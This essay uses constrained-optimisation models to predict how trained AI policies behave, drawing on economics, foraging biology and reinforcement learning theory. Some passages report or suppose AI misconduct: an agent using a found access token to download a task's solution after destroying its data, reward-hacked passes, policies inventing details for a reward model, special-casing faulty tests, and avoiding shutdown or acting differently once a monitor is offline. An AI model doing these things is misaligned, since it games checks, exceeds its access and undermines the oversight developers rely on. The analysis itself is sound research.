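# Predicting the behaviour of trained AI policies from optimisation under constraints

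## What an optimality model is and what a trained policy is

An optimality model predicts what an agent will do by assuming that the agent does as well as it can on a stated measure, within stated limits. Economists built such models for consumers and firms. Biologists adopted them for foraging animals, criminologists for offenders, and cognitive scientists for human thinking. AI researchers now apply them to systems trained by machine learning.

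Optimality models are attractive for AI because training is itself a search for high scores. Nobody can tell what a system will do by looking at its billions of parameters, but its developers usually know what score they trained it on and roughly what limits it worked under. One can therefore predict that it will behave in whatever way scores highest within those limits. How far to trust the prediction depends on what one assumes about the trained system, and people often assume more than they need to.

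### What training does to a policy

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does, such as a thermostat's rule for turning on the heat when a room is cold. For a language model, the observation is a prompt and the action is a response. The policy assigns each possible response a probability, which *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) writes as π(y | x), for response y and prompt x. The model's parameters, which are the strengths of the connections in its neural network, determine these probabilities, so changing the parameters changes the policy.

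Developers set the parameters in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, groups into pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Supervised fine-tuning does the same with a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole response, a program or another model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that fine-tuning pushes the model towards particular text one token at a time, while reinforcement learning from human feedback scores the response as a whole and can also push the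 model away from bad responses. The score is called the reward, and it is at best a proxy for what the developers want.

These stages can affect the same system quite differently. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) tested successive versions of one model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. The pass rate was 37.8% before reinforcement learning, 46.1% after it, and 70.2% in the released version, which had also gone through a final round of fine-tuning. Before reinforcement learning, 12.9% of attempts contained a loop in which the agent sent interrupt, exit or kill commands for five or more turns in a row. Reinforcement learning reduced this only to 11.6%, while the final fine-tuning brought it below 1%. *K2-Horizon* attributes that drop to the fine-tuning examples, in which the agent waits in 70.1% of the turns that follow unchanged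 terminal output. In the terminal portion of an earlier batch of training data, it waited in none of 446 such turns.

Talk of optimisation comes most easily with reinforcement learning, so the details of the algorithm matter. REINFORCE, the simple method on which several current ones build, tries to raise the expected reward

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ],

the average of the reward r over prompts and the policy's responses to them. It does so by repeating one step, with θ standing for the parameters:

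θ_new = θ_old + α · E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ].

The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that moves the parameters to make response y more probable, and α sets the step size. Each update therefore moves the parameters towards making the model's response more probable, by an amount that grows with the response's score.

The reward enters only as a multiplier on that push. No step copies r into the network, and once training ends the developers could delete the reward function without changing any parameter. Turner (2022) makes this point in *Reward is not the optimization target* and proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests something an agent must want. A network may still come to represent its reward, but this would have to be shown for the particular network, since the use of reward in training does not establish it.

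### The parts of the model, and an example

An optimality model has four parts: a set of available actions, an objective, one or more constraints, and the rule that the agent takes the best action the constraints allow. The objective is the quantity the modeller assumes the agent maximises. A constraint, such as limited time, computation or model capacity, restricts what the agent can choose. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, Naudé (2023) describes how AI took this scheme from economics and replaced utility with reward functions, or with loss functions, which training tries to lower.

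A modeller can easily get the list of actions wrong for a trained AI system, even though it looks like the simple part. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects anecdotes in which agents exploited whatever their environment allowed, including bugs in a physics engine that let them "surf" on boxes. The K2 Team give a more recent case, in which an agent had to recover records from a database log but destroyed the log by opening the database. At that point, a modeller would probably have listed failure as the only option left. The agent instead found an access token on the machine, used it to locate the task's public repository, downloaded a copy of the log and the intended recovery method, and passed. The team used a second AI model as a judge, and it flagged 24 of 500 passes as exploits of some kind.

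As an example where the list is complete, suppose an agent has ten units of effort to divide between two tasks. Putting a units into the first task yields 2√a and putting b units into the second yields √b, so both tasks have diminishing returns, and the first yields twice as much for the same effort. The objective is 2√a + √b. The constraint is a + b = 10, and neither a nor b can be negative.

At the best split, moving a little effort from one task to the other cannot increase the total value, so a little extra effort must add the same value on either task. It adds 1/√a per unit on the first task and 1/(2√b) on the second. Setting these equal gives √a = 2√b, so a = 4b, which puts 8 units on the first task and 2 on the second. The total value is 2√8 + √2, or about 7.07.

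The shadow price of a constraint is how much the best attainable objective rises when the constraint loosens by one unit. Here it equals the marginal return that the two tasks share at the optimum, 1/√8, or about 0.35. This rate is exact only for very small changes. Because returns diminish, an eleventh unit raises the best value to 7.42, a gain of slightly less than 0.35. The shadow price also yields predictions about whether the agent would add effort if it could. If each extra unit meant giving up 0.2 of the objective, the model predicts that the agent would add some, but at 0.5 per unit it would add none.

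A comparative static is a prediction of how the optimum moves when one condition changes. If the first task's weight falls from 2 to 1, the tasks become identical, so the best split is 5 and 5, with a value of 4.47 and a shadow price of about 0.22. Effort on the second task more than doubles although nothing about that task has changed, so someone studying it alone would have trouble explaining the increase. If the weights stay at their original values and the budget rises to 20 units, the best split is 16 and 4, the same proportions as before.

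In this example, a split of 9 and 1 and a split of 6.76 and 3.24 are both worth exactly 7, only 1% short of the maximum. An agent could therefore score within about 1% of the maximum while putting anywhere from 6.76 to 9 units into the first task. Huang and colleagues call a policy ε-optimal when its expected reward falls short of the maximum by no more than ε. This definition only limits the loss in reward, so where the objective is flat around its peak, we can infer rather little about what a policy does from knowing that it is ε-optimal.

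As-if maximisation is the claim that an agent's behaviour matches the maximum of an objective, whether or not anything inside the agent computes it. The idea has a formal root in decision theory, where, as Naudé recounts, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions will choose as if it were maximising expected utility. Milton Friedman later made as-if reasoning a general method in economics.

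Applied to a trained policy, the procedure has five steps. The analyst first chooses an objective, usually starting from what training rewarded, and then states the constraints, including oversight. The third step is to derive the best feasible behaviour and how it should shift when conditions change, and the fourth is to test these predictions against trained systems. If a prediction fails, the fifth step is to find out whether the error was in the objective, a constraint, or the assumption that the policy maximises anything.

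### Being near the optimum, being selected for it, and computing it

Someone who says that a trained policy "optimises" its objective could mean any of these:

1. The behaviour claim: what the policy does is close to the optimum.
2. The selection claim: training made the policy what it is by favouring whatever came closer to the optimum.
3. The computation claim: the policy itself works out the optimum, by representing the objective and finding the action that does best.

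The only safe inference among these is that a policy will behave optimally if it computes the optimum correctly and acts on the answer. There are counterexamples to each of the others.

Huang and colleagues construct a problem with a single prompt, where the starting model (the model before reinforcement learning) needs on average no more than six tries to produce an optimal response. They train it using REINFORCE with exact gradients, which removes sampling noise. In the first phase of training, the expected reward rises at every step while the probability of the optimal response falls almost to zero. REINFORCE's updates are largest for responses that the policy already gives often, so a common good answer can crowd out a better one. The number of steps needed to get within ε of the maximum expected reward then grows exponentially in 1/√ε. Adding a penalty for departing from the starting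 model does not help. The problem is a deliberate worst case, and they also prove that methods which keep moving the penalty's reference point to the most recent policy avoid the collapse, at least for a simplified class of models. Still, the result means that a rising reward curve is poor evidence that selection for reward has produced near-optimal behaviour.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the term "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the belief that training yields a model that satisfies its objective. They argue that this assumption is always false in practice because three errors add up: the network cannot represent every function, the training data only approximate the conditions of use, and the algorithm stops short of the best parameters it could reach. This argument is hard to fault as a case against exact optimality. It is a weaker objection to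 an optimality model, because the assumption concerns the best of all possible functions, while a modeller can include limited capacity in the constraints and ask only for the best function the network can represent. A forecast also needs the errors only to be small, not zero.

Selection also cannot favour a behaviour that never occurs. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), an essay about which internal patterns training reinforces, points out that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning some tricks that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them.

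Good behaviour does not show that reward selected it. In an optimality model of the terminal agent, waiting is the best response when the terminal stalls, because a loop of interrupt commands wastes turns. The released *K2-Horizon* agent does wait. Some of this waiting began under reinforcement learning, but it became the agent's settled response only after fine-tuning on demonstrations, where the training score measured how well the model predicted the example text. A modeller who attributed the whole habit to the task reward would describe the behaviour correctly but be largely wrong about its history, and would then mispredict the effect of changing the reward.

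Turner attacks the inference from what training selects for to what the policy computes. He notes that evolution selected animals for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that try to maximise it. Selection for reward is equally selection for anything that reliably accompanies reward in training. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly.

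In the effort example, suppose the first task had a weight of 2 throughout training and the policy settled on splitting its effort 8 and 2. We need only the behaviour claim to predict that it will keep this split under the same conditions. We don't need to know how the policy arrived at the split or what happens inside it.

If the developers are going to retrain the policy with the first task's weight at 1, the forecast is 5 and 5. This forecast requires the selection claim and some confidence that the new round of training will get close to its optimum, but it doesn't require the policy to compute anything.

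Prediction is harder when the weight drops to 1 after training has ended. A policy that computes the optimum will move to 5 and 5 at once, provided that it can observe the new weight and that its objective is the total value of the two tasks. A policy with a fixed habit will continue with 8 and 2, and get a total value of 4.24 instead of the possible 4.47. Their past behaviour could not have distinguished the two policies, because they act identically when the weight is 2. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's behaviour in one domain may not determine its behaviour outside it. Training on many weights would help, since a policy can learn to respond to the weight without computing the optimum, but the forecast's reliability would then depend on the range of weights that training covered.

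In this case, the forecast requires only as-if maximisation under the new conditions, and computation is the most obvious reason to expect it. Turner similarly defines a "reward optimizer" by its behaviour, as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The agent need not represent reward explicitly, but the definition depends on choices that ordinary training may never present. Forecasts about a deployed system often depend on such choices too, for instance when they concern what it will do once a monitor goes offline.

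## How constrained maximisation spread from economics to other fields

Economists argued about the difference between behaving optimally and computing the optimum decades before AI researchers encountered it in trained policies. Their models later spread to biology, law, cognitive science and AI. The mathematics changed little, but each field needs its own reasons to expect behaviour near the optimum. An argument for why a firm should come close to maximum profit is no reason to expect a bird's diet or a language model's answers to be close to optimal.

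### Scarcity and the form of choice

Other fields could borrow constrained maximisation more easily once economists stopped defining their subject as the study of material wealth. Lionel Robbins, in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), defined it as the study of how people choose among several ends when their time and means are limited and have alternative uses. Scarce means force a choice only if they have alternative uses. In his example, manna from heaven may have been scarce, but people who could neither trade it nor save it for later had nothing to economise. A man alone on an island who wants both income and leisure has to economise his time, because he cannot spend the same hour on both.

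Robbins called this an analytical definition because it picks out an aspect that any activity can have. He also said that the islander's behaviour "has the form of choice" whether or not the islander deliberates. Robbins was writing only about humans, but his definition doesn't require money, a market or conscious thought, so it fits a foraging bird about as well as a shopper.

Scarcity alone does not justify an optimality model, however. It means only that an agent must give up some of one thing to have more of another. An agent that splits its effort between two tasks at random faces the same trade-off and will usually miss the best split. Assuming that agents maximise therefore requires a further reason, and economists disagreed about what that reason was.

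### The as-if debate

*One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) recounts how Robert Hall and Charles Hitch cast doubt in 1939 on the obvious explanation for why firms stay near the textbook optimum, which is that people in business work out what is most profitable. They argued that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on full costs, not by the marginal calculations in the textbooks. If they were right, deliberate choice could not be what kept firms near that optimum.

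Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that "maximise profits" is not a usable instruction under uncertainty, because each action has a range of possible outcomes and these ranges overlap. If one action offers a higher average profit and another a smaller risk of loss, neither is "the maximum", although a person may prefer one to the other.

Alchian based predictions on survival instead of deliberation. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where travellers will still be driving later, even though none of them planned a route. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller changes course.

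The resulting forecasts are about populations. Suppose wages rise and every businessman truthfully reports that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happened to use less labour now have lower costs and are more likely to survive, so the average firm still comes to use less labour. Asking businessmen how they decide would therefore be a poor test of the prediction.

Alchian himself stressed that this kind of selection is weak. Firms need positive profits to survive, and these go to firms that do better than their actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everybody loafs. Long survival isn't good evidence of skill either. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss has lost his lead. After ten years,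 about a hundred pairs would still be playing by luck alone.

Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that a hypothesis should be tested by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. He proposed that the leaves on a tree are arranged as if each one sought the most sunlight, and that an expert billiard player shoots as if he knew the physics and could do the sums instantly. Friedman held that these hypotheses could stand even though nobody believes that leaves or players make such calculations. He also argued that firms behave as if they were maximising expected returns, and supported this partly with an argument from selection, that a firm whose behaviour did not approximate maximisation would be unlikely to stay in business for long.

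That last step relies more heavily on competition than Alchian did. It works if rivals are so good that a firm loses money unless it performs close to the best. Sidney Winter, another economist, objected that weak competition puts only weak pressure on firms. He also asked how success would spread, since firms cannot easily learn a profitable practice from a firm that never chose it deliberately.

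Treating predictive success as the only thing that matters is also of limited help in forecasting what will happen in conditions that nobody has tried. Friedman's own example was the formula for bodies falling in a vacuum, which works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather. He regarded the list of circumstances in which a formula works as part of the hypothesis, which experience would extend. This is sensible when tests are easy to run, but for untried conditions it helps to know why the formula works. Someone who knows that it neglects air resistance can predict that it will fail for a feather without dropping one. Similarly, someone who knows what keeps an agent's behaviour near the optimum is better placed to guess when the behaviour will depart from it.

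### Simon's dissent

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon agreed that agents choose under constraints, and added that some of those constraints are internal to the agent. A person's limited ability to calculate restricts their choices just as their top running speed does. An optimality modeller can accept all of this, but Simon disagreed with the tradition about what people do within their limits.

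In Simon's account, a person sets an aspiration level, looks at options one after another and takes the first that reaches it. He later called this satisficing. A man selling his house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and sell to the first buyer who offers that much. Chess players similarly look for a good move without insisting on the best. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ variations. When he searched for clearly winning positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations from each of the two starting positions he tried.

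He also worked out what an optimal house seller would do, so we can see where the two theories differ. The best acceptance price today equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing today and choosing optimally afterwards. Suppose the seller must sell by the third day and gets one offer a day, equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. On the last day he must take whatever he is offered, which is $15,000 on average, so $15,000 is the best acceptance price on the second day. The second day's offer has a 50% chance of beating that, and offers that do average $17,500. A seller who reaches the second day can therefore expect the average of $17,500 and $15,000, which is $16,250, and this is the best acceptance price on the first day. With a fourth day, the first day's price would rise to about $16,950.

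Now suppose the first offer is $16,500. An optimal seller accepts it if he has three days and refuses it if he has four. A seller with a fixed aspiration level of $15,000 accepts in both cases. Watching one sale under the three-day limit would not show which kind of seller he was, but changing the deadline could.

Simon considered whether satisficing is just maximising with the cost of search included. He wrote that there would be an optimal amount of persistence if the agent could measure payoffs and search costs on one scale, but his central argument was that agents generally know neither the costs nor the weights needed to combine them. The optimal seller has to know the distribution of offers on every later day, whereas the ordinary seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. Aspirations rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find,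 so repeated choices may end up fairly close to the optimum, but only after enough experience.

Satisficing makes behaviour harder to predict. If several options are good enough, the choice depends on which one the agent examines first, and Simon admitted that for cases like chess there was no theory of that order. An observer can see the order in which offers for a house arrive, but often can't see the order in which an AI agent considers possible solutions.

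### The same arithmetic in other fields

Biologists took up the method in 1966, when the ecologists Robert MacArthur and Eric Pianka published *On optimal use of a patchy environment* back to back with a paper by J. M. Emlen. A simple version of their problem shows that the mathematics depends little on its subject. Suppose a bird can eat large insects, which give 10 units of energy and take 5 seconds to eat, or small ones, which give 4 units and take 8 seconds. If it needs 20 seconds on average to find a large insect, eating only large ones brings in 10 units every 25 seconds, or 0.4 per second. A small insect gives 0.5 per second while the bird eats it, so the bird should eat small ones too.

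If large insects become common enough to find every 5 seconds, eating only those brings in 10 units every 10 seconds, or 1 per second. Stopping for a small insect is now a loss, however many there are. The general prediction is that diets contract when food is abundant and expand when it is scarce. Pianka (1988), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, describes this prediction as exceedingly robust.

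If we replace energy with fees and insects with customers, these numbers show when a plumber should turn down small jobs. If we replace energy with reward and seconds with tokens, they show which tasks an AI agent on a fixed token budget should skip. A plumber can do this calculation but a bird presumably can't, so the biological models rely on two assumptions instead. Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov set them out in *Optimal foraging* (1977): an animal's fitness depends on how efficiently it forages, measured in some "currency" that is usually energy, and natural selection has produced animals that forage so as to maximise this fitness. A biologist who doubts either assumption has a reason to doubt the forecast for the bird, but the forecast for the plumber doesn't depend on them.

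The method spread to law without any selection argument. Gary Becker adopted Robbins's definition of economics, according to a Cato Institute review. His *Crime and Punishment* (1968) assumes that a person commits a crime if it offers more expected utility than other uses of their time and resources. Prison removes some offenders who misjudge their chances, but it also removes unlucky ones, and it hardly leaves behind a population of good calculators. Becker's model therefore depends on individuals themselves responding to the prospect of punishment.

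In cognitive science, John Anderson's *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990) proposed rational analysis, in which the researcher specifies the mind's goal and the structure of its environment, assumes as little as possible about limits on computation, derives the best behaviour and compares it with the data. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths included these limits in their account of resource-rational analysis (2020). *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) summarises its central quantity, the value of a computation, as the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for the deliberation.

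This looks like the calculation that Simon thought people could not do. The defence is that the researcher does the calculation, while the person only needs to have learned habits that come close to its result. In one of the models that Oh and Gobet describe, people learn from experience which way of thinking suits which type of problem. This defence is reasonable for familiar problems with prompt feedback, but much less convincing for a decision that someone faces once.

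AI researchers have borrowed from both economics and cognitive science. Naudé quotes a description of the field as an attempt to build a "synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. Here the developers write the objective themselves, so they can put into training what a psychologist could only hypothesise. Oh and Gobet give the example of a method by De Sabbata and colleagues (2024) that rewards a language model's reasoning z about a question x, with correct answer y, by

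R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ · l(z).

The first two terms measure how much more probable the reasoning makes the correct answer. The last is a penalty of γ for each token of the reasoning's length l(z). Models trained this way wrote longer reasoning for hard problems than for easy ones, as the value of computation predicts.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied a different part of economics, contract theory, to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). They compare a reward function to an employment contract, which can't cover every situation that might arise. Human workers fill many of the gaps from social norms and the law. An AI system that maximises its stated reward can't draw on these unless somebody supplies them, so contract theory applies to AI systems, but they lack part of what makes real contracts work.

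| Field | Objective | Typical constraints | Process expected to bring behaviour near the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | Utility for consumers, profit for firms | Budgets, time, technology, prices | Deliberate choice; competition, in the case of firms |
| Biology | Fitness, often measured as energy per unit of time | Time to find and eat food, the animal's body and senses | Natural selection |
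| Law | The offender's expected utility | Chance and severity of punishment, other uses of time | Deliberate choice |
| Cognitive science | Quality of decisions, minus the cost of thinking in resource-rational models | Time, memory, computation | Evolution and learning |
| AI | Reward or another training score | Model capacity, data, computation, oversight | Training |

### How far training resembles selection

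Alchian doubted that firms could reach an optimum by trial and error. He gave two conditions for it to work, and they are a good starting point for thinking about training. The firm must be able to compare the result of a trial with the results of other actions, and every step towards the best position must be an improvement. He wrote that a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of one rock, but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. Trial and error is even less reliable when the environment changes, because the firm can no longer tell whether its new action or the new environment caused the result.

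Training meets the condition about comparison far better than business does, because a model can attempt the same problem a thousand times and the same program can score every attempt. Training does no better than the grasshopper on the other condition, because gradient methods follow the slope from the current parameters.

The resemblance to natural selection can be made exact in a simple case. The replicator equation, a standard model of selection in a large population, gives the growth of a type's share x_i as

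dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄),

where f_i is the type's fitness and f̄ is the population's average fitness. A fitter type always gains on a less fit one, however rare it is. Now take a policy that stores one number z for each possible response to a single prompt and sets each response's probability in proportion to e^z. An exact REINFORCE step changes the number for response y in proportion to

π(y) · (r(y) − J),

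where J is the policy's current average reward.

The two formulas look nearly identical, but the second describes a change in z, which is the response's probability on a logarithmic scale. A response's current probability therefore affects how fast it gains on the others. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and probabilities of 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50. The average reward is 0.451. The best response's z rises by 0.01 × 0.549, or about 0.005, times the step size, while the second-best's rises by 0.49 × 0.449, or about 0.220, times the step size. The second-best response therefore gains on the best one, which could not happen under the replicator equation.

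This mechanism causes the collapse that Huang and colleagues proved. The methods that avoid the collapse do so by penalising departure from the most recent policy, and they behave more like natural selection. If each of their steps is solved exactly, the change in the odds between two responses depends only on their difference in reward. So whether training resembles natural selection depends partly on the algorithm.

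Another difference is where new behaviour comes from. Alchian separated the probability that a practice appears from the probability that it survives once tried. Genetic mutations arise whether or not they will help, and reinforcement learning likewise depends on what the policy happens to try. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't, because its examples can push the model towards text it would almost never have written. An argument from selection therefore fits reinforcement learning better than supervised fine-tuning, which gave the K2 Team's terminal agent most of its waiting habit.

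Winter's worry about how success spreads matters less for a neural network. Each update starts from exactly the parameters the previous one left, so a lucky improvement can persist without anyone understanding it, although an update for one task can disrupt the network's behaviour on another.

The largest difference is that training ends, while markets and natural selection keep operating when conditions change. This is why, in Alchian's example, the traffic out of Chicago shifts when the petrol moves to another road. A policy with fixed parameters can adjust only through something it learned earlier. Developers still keep some models and withdraw others, but this is closer to Alchian's market, where a product only has to beat its rivals.

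Training is therefore a better reason than market competition to expect near-optimal behaviour on the training tasks, at least where the policy tries good responses often enough. It is a worse reason to expect such behaviour under conditions that arise later. Even with retraining, a forecast of change can be wrong if the policy did not start at the optimum. Alchian gave this warning about forecasts of the effects of taxes and minimum wages. In the earlier effort example, halving the first task's weight moves the optimum from 8 units on that task to 5, a fall of 3. A policy that had settled on 6.76 units, where the value is only 1% below its maximum, would fall by only 1.76 to reach the new optimum.

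### When a failed story gives way to another

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made the best-known attack on this style of explanation in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). Spandrels are the tapering spaces left over where a dome rests on arches. The mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that a visitor might think the architect created the spaces to hold them. Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of making the same mistake about animals. They said biologists divided an organism into traits, told a story about what each trait was good for, and replaced any story that failed with another. Biologists seldom considered that a trait might be a by-product of how the body develops, or the result of chance. *Optimal Foraging and Adaptational Hypotheses*, a UC Santa Cruz course page, credits the attack with setting off a flurry of work on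 foraging.

A modeller can easily do the same with a trained policy. Suppose he had predicted that the K2 Team's agent would wait for a stalled terminal, and then saw it send one interrupt command after another. He could say that the agent discounts the future heavily, that it values the information an interrupt might produce, or that wasted turns don't reduce its utility. Any of these explanations would preserve the claim that it was maximising something. The K2 Team instead looked for the cause in the training data.

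The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith had already given the standard reply in *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978), which answered earlier criticism by Lewontin. He argued that biologists who test an optimality model are testing its particular assumptions about what selection maximises, what the constraints are and how the trait is inherited, not whether nature optimises. Geoffrey Parker and Maynard Smith built a procedure around this in *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology* (1990). The biologist states these assumptions openly, derives predictions, and revises the assumptions if the predictions fail.

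Suppose the bird goes on eating small insects when large ones are plentiful. The biologist might propose a new constraint, that the bird can't tell small insects from large ones until it has caught them. This can be tested, because it implies that the bird should become choosier if the small insects are painted a different colour. If it doesn't, the new constraint was wrong as well. Gould and Lewontin's complaint applies in full when an added constraint leads to no new predictions.

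The reply is a good defence of the practice, but it greatly limits what the tests can show. If a test takes optimality for granted, a failed prediction can't count against optimality. A successful prediction can't establish it either, since a fixed habit may produce the same behaviour. Any behaviour also maximises some objective, even if only the objective of doing exactly what the agent did. Support for the maximising assumption therefore has to come from other evidence. For a trained policy, the relevant evidence is whether it tried the better behaviour during training, whether that behaviour scored higher, and whether training ran long enough for the difference in score to change the policy.

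Biologists can accept this concession because they mainly want to understand an adaptation, and they can still learn something about its constraints from a failed model. A developer deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, however, needs the forecast to be right the first time. Even if he has described the agent's reward and constraints correctly, the forecast can fail because the agent never maximised anything.

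## Choosing the objective from the training process

A forecaster who accepts that a trained policy optimises something still has to say what its objective is. The objective could be to minimise the pre-training loss, to maximise the reward from reinforcement learning, or to maximise whatever leads training to reinforce a pattern of behaviour, which is not always the reward. The forecaster can also leave the objective open and ask which actions would be best for most objectives.

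Different candidate objectives lead to different predictions for the same system. Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program until it passes a set of tests, but one test is faulty and accepts only a wrong answer. An agent that writes whatever usually follows such a request in its training text will make an ordinary repair and fail the faulty test, whereas one that maximises reward will add a special case to produce the wrong answer. If we don't assume an objective, we can predict almost nothing about the repair, but we might still predict that the agent will avoid being shut down halfway through, because most goals are easier to pursue while it is running.

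### The pre-training loss

In pre-training, the loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.61 when p is 0.01. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the training text.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used this objective to predict where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would make mistakes. They adapted Anderson's rational analysis by replacing the mind's goal with next-word prediction, its environment with Internet text, and its computational limits with those of a neural network. Their most surprising prediction was that a model would do worse when the correct answer was improbable text, even on tasks where a simple rule determines the answer and its probability should not matter.

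Their argument uses Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) · P(output).

The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is in general. In a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, only one decoded message fits the coded one. The first factor is zero for every other message, so the second shouldn't matter. But a real network estimates the first factor imperfectly and gives wrong answers some probability. Suppose it estimates that the coded message is 20 times more probable under the right answer than under a certain wrong one. If both answers are equally common in ordinary text, the right one gets 20 times the probability of the wrong one. If the wrong answer is 100 times more common, it gets 5 times the probability of the right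 one.

The experiments matched the prediction. McCoy and colleagues took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with improbable ones, and then shuffled the words to make the sentences even less probable. With a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the high-probability sentences and 13% of the low-probability ones. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words fell from 97% for high-probability sentences to 53% for low-probability ones. Its errors also tended towards familiar text. For example, it decoded the made-up name "Annathon" as "Annabeth".

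This prediction does not follow from the loss alone, because a network with unlimited capacity and data would decode nearly every message, whether common or rare. We expect errors because the network is limited, and the loss leads us to expect that those errors will lean towards common text. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some cases are harder than others, not that models cannot do them. Such a forecast can remain correct as models improve, until they stop making errors.

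OpenAI's o1 provided a harder test in 2024, because its developers had trained it with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it several of the same tasks. o1 decoded 92% of the cipher messages with the most probable answers and 47% of those with the least probable. Both figures are much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is about as wide as GPT-4's. The effect also appeared in how much o1 reasoned. It formed acronyms correctly 100% of the time from the first letters of words and 99.9% of the time from the second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second task, which is much rarer.

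Later reasoning models improved further. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3-mini on ciphers with all 25 possible shifts. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini decoded 98.4% of the words, while Llama 3.1 405B, a large model without reasoning training, decoded 44% with the same simple prompt. This suggests that the rarity of a shift barely mattered for o3-mini. The test doesn't show whether the rarity of an answer still mattered, because all the words came from the most probable group.

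McCoy and colleagues concluded from the o1 results that a full analysis has to cover every kind of optimisation used to train a system. This is sensible, but it makes forecasting harder, because the effects of the stages do not simply add up. What reinforcement learning can achieve depends partly on the text the model was trained on beforehand. Tsilivis et al. (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied models learning to tell whether a string of d bits contains an odd or even number of ones. They proved for a simplified model that next-token prediction followed by reinforcement learning can learn this task efficiently, provided that the share of long worked solutions in the training data is not exponentially small in d.

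Associations in the training text can also determine what a prompt does. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses as a first example an experiment that replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in training. Nothing in the meaning of "duck duck goose" suggests using it to ask a model to reason. The pre-training loss is a better guide to the instruction's effect here than any purpose we might read into the words.

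### Turner's case against reward

Once reinforcement learning begins, reward is the obvious candidate for the objective. It often predicts behaviour well on tasks like those in training. For example, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that policies learned to invent details when a reward model rewarded confident specifics. Predicting this requires assuming only that training selected for reward. Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes the much stronger claim that the policy will pursue reward wherever it can get it.

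Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which are mostly about rubbish and bins. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no motive to press it, because training has never strengthened a computation that chose actions to get the button pressed. A robot that had come to care about clearing rubbish may even have a motive to leave the button alone, since it could foresee that pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and lead it to clear less rubbish.

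He also answers those who rely on proofs that reinforcement learning finds the optimal policy. These proofs assume that the algorithm explores everything enough. If people learned this way, and cocaine on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, they would eventually go there and take it. Real agents don't explore like this, and a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so the proofs don't apply to real agents.

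Turner expects intelligent agents to have some weaker values concerning reward, and he allows that some algorithm might produce a policy that mainly seeks it. But selection for reward also favours whatever regularly accompanies it, as with the red object described earlier. Anyone who expects the policy to seek reward in particular therefore needs to explain how computations about reward arose in the network and why training strengthened them more than the alternatives. They need this explanation even if such policies turn out to be common.

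Turner mentions a reason why training on varied tasks might favour caring about reward. If an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, a habit such as turning left at dead ends is reinforced only in mazes, while a habit of working out what will score well can be reinforced in both. He replies that caring about reward is still only one of the motives that would produce the rewarded behaviour. He also wrote that he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pre-trained language model. This gap has become important because such a model has already been trained on text about graders, unit tests and reinforcement learning, so it can have the concept of reward before this training starts.

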